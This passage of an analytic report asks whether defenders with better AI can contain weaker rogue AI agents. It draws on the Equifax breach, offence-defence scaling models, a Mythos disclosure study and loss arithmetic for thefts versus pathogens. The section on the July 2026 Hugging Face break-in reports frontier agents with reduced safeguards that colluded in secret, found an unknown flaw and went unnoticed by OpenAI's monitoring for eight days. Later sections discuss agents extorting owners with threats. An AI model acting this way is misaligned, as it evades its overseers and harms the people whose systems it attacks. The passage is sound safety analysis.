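Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for organizations that rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19 per cent had given any staff security training in the past year. These figures are imperfect evidence of how quickly businesses install updates, because a business without a policy may have computers that update automatically and one with a policy may not follow it.

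The main case is Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. On 6 March 2017, the makers of open-source software that Equifax used announced a serious flaw in it. The US Department of Homeland Security alerted the company, which began patching at once and thought it had finished within days. But it had missed an old web application. Intruders got in through it on 13 May, and Equifax did not notice them until the end of July. They took records on about 148 million Americans.

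Equifax had an IT department, a security executive and regular audits. Years earlier, one audit had found eight deficiencies in how it handled patches and recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of its systems, but the company did not make these changes in time. Murphy and Stone think an AI system that tracks the software a company runs would probably have found the forgotten application. It would not have needed to be a frontier system. But even a more capable system could not have given Equifax an accurate list of its computers unless somebody had connected it to the company's network.

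Murphy and Stone expect such organisations to benefit from better AI mainly through their suppliers. When a large software company uses AI to find and fix flaws in its products, customers get the fixes with the next update. This is the strongest reason to think that premise 2 could hold for ordinary organisations. Supplier updates work best for phones, browsers and cloud services that update automatically, and much less well for software that a company wrote for itself or old equipment that cannot be switched off during working hours. Tools that watch a company's network have to fit that particular network, so they are harder to spread than tools that review code.

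Like Irregular, Murphy and Stone expect that a shortage of attackers will no longer protect neglected organisations as AI makes attacks cheaper. They also expect most companies to spend more on security only after an attack. If many companies are attacked in the same few months, they would compete for the same small pool of specialists, and the average repair time would rise just when defenders needed it to fall. Murphy and Stone, writing in 2025, rely mostly on surveys and on cases that went badly, so they show that slow organisations exist and are exposed, but not how many there are.

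Cost is a separate obstacle. *Tipping the Scales*, a CNAS report (Withers, 2025), points out that traditional security software costs almost nothing to run once it is written, so a company can use it on everything it owns. Frontier AI costs money each time it runs, and a defender has to pay to check every system, while an attacker can choose a few. If a thorough check of one system cost $46, as much as a full attack run with GLM-5.2 in AISI's tests, an organisation with 2,000 systems would pay $92,000 for each round of checks, and an agent that attacked 20 of them would pay $920.

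Several things weaken this objection. Withers considers the case for AI's benefits to defenders strong, and does not claim that the evidence favours attackers. He discusses that possibility at length because its consequences would be serious. He expects the cost problem to matter most with well-funded attackers, and few rogue agents are likely to be well funded. Defenders can also share the cost of finding flaws in widely used software, because each flaw needs to be found only once.

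Defenders can also prepare for weak agents more cheaply. If an agent runs on an open-weight model, a defender can run the same model against its own systems first, at the same low price per system, to find the weaknesses the agent would exploit. This requires no lead, but somebody has to run the checks, read the results and make the repairs, and a doctor's practice may have nobody to do this.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of response speed

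When an attack comes without warning, defenders have to rely on how quickly they respond. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented test of this involving rogue agents, but it does not test how defenders cope with weak ones, because the attackers were frontier systems. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, they were running with reduced safeguards. They obtained login credentials and found a previously unknown flaw on their way into Hugging Face's production systems. Defenders had no head start on that flaw, and no patch for it existed.

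OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days after locking the agents out. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agents on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI concluded that they had probably carried out the attack.

Hugging Face stopped the agents within about two days, while OpenAI took eight days from the start of the attack to notice them. OpenAI had the better AI and owned the machines the agents were running on, but this did not make its response faster because its monitoring failed to pick up the activity in time, even though there was a lot of it. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

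The delay did limited damage because OpenAI could still shut the agents down. If they had been copying themselves onto other people's machines and doubling every three days, there would have been more than six times as many on 19 July as on 11 July.

*Sovereign by necessity?* argues that the incident was mainly a failure of containment, which any organisation can practise on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model. This is encouraging for small defenders, because basic measures such as separating systems and restricting credentials also hinder weaker agents. But an organisation still has to notice an intruder that gets past them. Staff at Hugging Face, a technology company, removed the agents in about two days, while the intruders at Equifax had eleven weeks.

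## Whether stronger defence stops weaker attack

Hugging Face and Equifax both had to respond after intruders were inside. Suppose instead that a defender has a better AI system than the rogue agent and is already running it when the attack comes. Premise 3 was that the better system then wins, and premise 4 was that people can tolerate or repair whatever gets through. Whether these premises hold depends on the kind of harm, because the weaker side gets nothing in some conflicts but can do great damage while losing in others.

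### Winning a contest and preventing harm

Financial trading is an example of what Pilz and colleagues call zero-sum competition, in which all the value comes from performing better than an opponent. A slightly faster trader can profit from tiny price differences before anybody else does. If a rogue agent spots 100 such opportunities in a day but a trading firm reaches each one a millisecond earlier, the agent earns nothing, however good it is in absolute terms. A small lead is therefore enough to shut it out.

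If a rogue agent and a defender's system fight for control of a server, and the defender's system is better at it, the defender ends up with the server. But in the ten minutes before it loses, the agent may delete the records or send copies elsewhere, and winning the server back does not undo that.

In trading, the two sides compete for a fixed pool of money, and the stronger one can take all of it. Sabotage has no such pool. Each successful attack adds harm, and stopping other attacks does not undo it. If defenders stop 99 of 100 attacks on hospitals, the one that succeeds still puts a hospital out of action.

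### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a broader version of this question in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He was concerned with unaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals conflict with people's. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence", which is influence they can decide how to use later. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes do at least as well as an opponent by using the opponent's strategy.

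Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. Divide the people into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group can do as well as the AI, people together keep 99 per cent of the influence. For this, they need AI that works for them and is at least as good as the unaligned system. Defenders with a lead should do better still. This is a good reason to doubt that weak rogue agents could gradually outcompete everybody else.

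However, the argument concerns shares of influence, which always add up to 100 per cent. The exceptions that matter most for rogue agents are threats and destruction, because they can make everyone worse off. If a conflict destroys a fifth of everything, people could keep 99 per cent of what remains and still have lost about a fifth of what they had. Copying the agent's strategy doesn't help either, because an agent that runs on stolen machines has little to lose if people destroy something in return.

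A threat can work even if the agent destroys nothing. Suppose an agent threatens to stop a factory, which would cost the owner $1 million, and the owner thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. Paying up to $100,000 then looks better than taking the risk, provided that payment ends the threat. Better defence lowers the chance of success, and at 1 per cent the owner would pay no more than $10,000. The owner could also adopt a policy of refusing every demand, but that deters only agents that would stop making threats if nobody paid.

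In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people may not understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that respects its user's short-term preferences, including mistaken ones, could then lose to one that plans far ahead. Christiano replied that he meant an AI that acquires influence on its user's behalf and knows as much as unaligned systems do about which resources will be useful. Dai found this too vague, and the two did not settle it. The objection is less worrying when the rogue agent is weaker, since the defenders' system should be able to work out what the agent is doing.

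Christiano added that the assumption could also fail if people gave their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This does apply to weak agents, since an agent that can persuade someone to give it money or a server does not have to win a contest for them.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Copying an attacker's strategy does not prevent destruction, so defenders have to stop the attacks. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies what happens to the offence-defence balance when both sides spend more. Earlier definitions often treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million just overcomes $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe let the ratio depend on the level of spending.

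Their simplest example is a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little, because attackers can go around it, while a wall along the whole border may stop them. The second half of the money spent on the wall therefore buys far more protection than the first.

They found the same pattern in a model of unknown software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and one unit of effort finds one of them. An attacker spends *A* units and the defenders spend *D*. The number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defenders miss is, on average,

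E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defenders have missed. The table gives the results for a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defenders find | Usable flaws for an equally strong attacker | Usable flaws for an attacker with a quarter of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 18.8 | 4.7 |
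| 50 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 75 | 18.8 | 4.7 |
| 90 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

As both sides improve, attackers do better at first and then worse. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. The defenders' fourfold lead in the last column removes three quarters of the attacker's usable flaws at every level, but removes all of them only when the defenders have found every flaw. The weak attacker does almost three times as well in the middle of the table as at the top, although the defenders are four times as strong in both rows. General progress in AI could therefore help weak rogue agents for a while, even if the defenders' lead stays the same.

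The model assumes that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other finds. If both sides instead found flaws in the same order, easiest first, an attacker with a quarter of the effort would find only flaws that the defenders already knew about, and the last column would be zero throughout. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that more overlap between the two sides' findings favours defence, and suggest that the findings of highly optimised tools might overlap more than people's do. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), however, suggest in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that because AI outputs are partly random, the two sides may find different flaws in the same system. Attackers could then exploit some that defenders missed, even if the defenders spent more on searching.

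The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger show some overlap, as does the smart-contract scan in which two models found the same two flaws. But defenders need to know how many flaws a weaker model finds that a stronger one misses, and neither result shows this.

The model also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders know about it. If defenders found all 100 flaws but fixed only 70, an attacker that found 25 could still use about seven or eight of them.

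### Where more spending keeps helping the attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, full protection at any one point must stop an attack there. Second, defenders must be able to protect every point fully if they spend enough. Third, attackers must be able to find gaps when defenders spend less. Fourth, an attack must do noticeable harm if it succeeds at any point, and fail only if it is stopped at all of them. Maintained software roughly meets all four conditions if defenders can find and fix flaws faster than developers add new ones.

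Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors get in each other's way and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. If an attacker launches *A* missiles and a defender launches *D* interceptors, each of which hits with probability *P*, and an undisturbed missile hits the ship with probability *Q*, the expected number of hits is

E[*S*] = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

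Suppose a defender launches two interceptors at every missile, each interceptor has a one-half chance of stopping it, and every missile that gets through hits its target. A quarter of the missiles get through, so on average ten missiles produce 2.5 hits and a thousand produce 250. The harm grows in proportion to the number of missiles even though the defender keeps the same advantage.

Fraudulent messages may be more like missiles than software flaws, because defenders have to stop each one separately. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing to future work, so this is only an analogy. If it holds, an AI advance that let attackers and defenders do a hundred times as much could make software safer and fraud a hundred times more common.

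### When a task has a ceiling

A lead can also become less useful when performance on a task nears its upper limit. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, which AI systems have done with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s. Other tasks have a limit in practice. A weak language model in a content filter may already catch most harmful phrases, so a much better one improves the filter only slightly. Once leaders reach such a limit, further progress barely helps them, while followers continue to catch up.

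In trading, a tiny lead can decide who gets the money. On tasks where performance has a ceiling, even a large lead in general capability may make no difference, because a weaker system near the ceiling is already good enough. GPT-6 Astra now has a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on 41 flaws in browser software. When an open-weight model also gets a perfect score, frontier models will have no lead in attacking those flaws, although they may still be far ahead on harder ones.

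Performance ceilings can also help defenders, because even the best model cannot break into a program through a flaw that isn't there. Pilz and colleagues argue that when both sides are near a ceiling, the outcome depends on whether the capability inherently favours attack or defence. Leaders can run more copies of their models, which should help them watch thousands of networks at once but won't necessarily help with a problem that none of the copies can solve.

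Attackers and defenders can face different limits, as the example of a toxic agent shows. A model that predicts protein structures might help somebody design a harmful molecule, and the designer needs only one that works. A treatment has to counteract that molecule without harming the patient, and enough of it has to be made and delivered in time. A better protein model helps design the treatment but helps much less with manufacturing and delivery. A weaker model may therefore be good enough for attack even when a stronger one is not good enough for defence.

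Pilz and colleagues offer this as a possibility and report no experiment that tests it. A rogue agent would also need a laboratory, or people willing to work in one. But they give another reason why a lead in general models may not protect people here. Training AlphaFold, a leading protein model, took about a thousandth as much computation as training GPT-3, a language model developed in the same year. Companies that outspend everyone on general models may have no comparable lead in specialised biological ones.

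### Evidence from software

Guo and colleagues predicted in 2025 that frontier AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term. One reason is that most defensive tools also work for attack. An intruder can use the same flaw-finding program as a system's owner, and could adapt an automatic update system to install malicious software.

Another reason is that mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose attempt fails can usually try again, whereas a faulty automatic repair may break a working system. False alarms also burden defenders. If a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless events, a network with a million such events a day produces about a thousand false alarms. Defenders also need time to install repairs, and Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems.

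A familiar argument is that an attacker has to succeed only once, while defenders have to stop every attack. That is true of breaking in, but an intruder inside a monitored network has to avoid detection at every step, so the argument is strongest for networks that nobody monitors.

The prediction was also based on weaker models. Guo and colleagues described Claude 3.5 Sonnet as matching a cybersecurity practitioner but falling short of an expert, and found that AI had hardly begun to help with repairs outside research. They mentioned an exception, the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Systems built for the competition found and patched real flaws that nobody had known about, including one in SQLite, a widely used database program. But they had no opponents trying to exploit the same flaws, so the competition could not show whether defenders would patch flaws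 before attackers used them.

More recent evidence comes from Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the software flaws published by the large American companies that first received Claude Mythos Preview with those published by Chinese and Russian technology companies, which could not use the model. The Chinese companies could use other AI models, so the study measures the effect of having a better model, which is close to the question in premise 3.

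Companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and took no longer to fix reported ones. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of these companies' flaws within a month of disclosure. Mosk also found that this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese companies, but the number of flaws exploited did not change.

The first of these results sounds much better for defenders than the second, but arithmetic explains most of the difference. Suppose attackers exploited 14 of 1,000 flaws before the launch, or 1.4 per cent. If companies then disclosed 2,500 flaws and attackers still exploited 14, the share would fall by 60 per cent, to 0.56 per cent. Mosk estimates a fall of about two thirds.

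The study is therefore good evidence that publishing many more flaws did not help attackers, which was a serious worry, but only weak evidence that the better model reduced attacks. If companies had mainly been finding flaws that attackers were about to use, the number exploited should have fallen. It seems more likely that they found many flaws attackers had not yet reached. Fixing those flaws could still be valuable once weaker models can find them, but a study covering a few months could not detect that.

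Mosk lists other limitations. Anthropic chose the companies, disclosure rules differ between countries, and the data do not show whether users installed the fixes. Most attackers in those months were also probably people, with or without AI, rather than rogue agents.

One finding suggests that a lead can protect people who don't have it. Mythos Preview took over part of the work of independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, and they shifted their efforts to the software of companies without access to it. Those who had worked only on the code of companies with access reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many elsewhere.

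### How leading defenders could win in the long run

One argument for the defenders is that a program has a limited number of flaws, so a strong enough model could find nearly all of them, and one repair can protect every user who installs it. Developers can also examine a program before they release it, when a rogue agent usually has no access to it. Guo and colleagues expect the balance to shift gradually towards defenders for similar reasons, as AI writes and checks repairs and companies give defenders early access to new models.

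They also hope that AI will make formal verification affordable. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has certain properties, such as never letting one user read another's data. The proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts tens of person-years, and every update can require new ones. If AI did most of that work, developers could rule out whole classes of flaws. Attackers would have to spend more on each successful break-in, and attacks would become unprofitable first for agents with little money.

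The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is also fairly optimistic. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, it thinks AI can ultimately be a net positive for security, but only if defenders adopt it at least as quickly as attackers do.

New software complicates this argument. Suppose developers introduce λ new flaws a month, and that defenders find and repair each flaw at a rate δ while attackers find it at a rate α. The attackers reach a flaw first with probability α/(α + δ), so on average they get

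λ × α / (α + δ)

usable flaws a month. If developers introduce 100 flaws a month and defenders are nine times as fast as attackers, attackers get ten. If both sides become ten times faster, attackers still get ten. A constant lead leaves a constant supply of usable flaws, however good the defenders' best system becomes.

Checking programs before release changes this, because it reduces λ. If a frontier system removed 95 of every 100 flaws before release, attackers nine times slower than the defenders would get one of the remaining flaws every two months. Defenders would do better still if most of those flaws were too hard for weaker models. A lead could therefore plausibly protect well-maintained software from weaker agents eventually, at least against attacks that need an unknown flaw.

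The argument does not show when this will happen, though. In the table of 100 flaws, attackers do best when both sides have found about half of them, and nobody knows how close today's software is to that point. The argument also does not apply to old devices that nobody updates, or to attacks that work by deceiving people. It does not apply to biology either, since nobody can examine and repair the human body before release, as developers can with software.

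### Which losses people can tolerate

Since some attacks will succeed even against good defences, premise 4 matters as well. A simple formula shows how it depends on the kind of harm. Let *n* be the number of attempts a year, *s* the share that defenders stop, *h* the loss from each success and *r* the share of that loss that people can later make good. The expected loss per year is

*n* × (1 − *s*) × *h* × (1 − *r*)

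Premise 3 is about *s*, and premise 4 is about everything after *s*. The table compares frequent small thefts with the release of a pathogen that causes a pandemic. The numbers are illustrative, and in both cases the defenders' lead lets them stop 99 per cent of attempts.

| | Small thefts | Pathogen release |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 0.01, or one in a century |
| Share stopped | 99% | 99% |
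| Successes per year | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Loss per success | $2,000 | $10 trillion |
| Share later recovered | 50% | 0% |
| Expected loss per year | $100,000 | $1 billion |

With the same lead, defenders face an expected loss 10,000 times as large from pathogens as from theft, even though attempted thefts are a million times as common. To cut the loss from pathogens to $100,000 a year, they would have to stop all but one in a million attempts.

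The conclusion holds even if the numbers change a lot. If attempts came once in 10,000 years and a pandemic cost only $1 trillion, the expected loss would still be $1 million a year, ten times the loss from theft. The conclusion would reverse if attempts were much rarer than that, or if defenders were far better at stopping pathogens than thefts. Given the argument about toxins, though, they may well be worse at stopping pathogens.

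Averages also don't show how differently thefts and pathogen releases are spread over time. With an average of 100 thefts a year, most years bring between 80 and 120, so people can insure against them. Defenders also learn from each theft which weakness to fix before the next one. Almost every year would pass without a pathogen release, so a long quiet period would be little evidence of whether the defences worked. At the rate in the table, the chance of at least one successful release in 50 years is about 0.5 per cent. If defenders stopped only 90 per cent of attempts, it would be about 5 per cent. They would learn from the first failure too, but only after most of the harm was done.

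Small thefts are not always tolerable. Thefts that exploit one widespread flaw could all happen in the same week, which would make them much harder to insure. The stolen money can also pay for other harms. In the table, victims lose $200,000 before any recovery. If a single agent took all of it, it could pay for more than 4,000 full attack runs at $46 each, AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2.

Many harms are neither fully repairable nor wholly permanent, and a single attack can cause both repairable and permanent harm. After WannaCry, hospitals could rebook most of the cancelled appointments, but a delay might permanently harm a patient with suspected cancer. If the defenders' lead over attackers keeps such attacks rare, that may be enough for the health service as a whole but not for that patient.

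Defenders can do more against pathogens by reducing the number of attempted attacks than by relying on a better AI system after an attack. This supports the advice from Pilz and colleagues to restrict the spread of the capabilities needed for such attacks.
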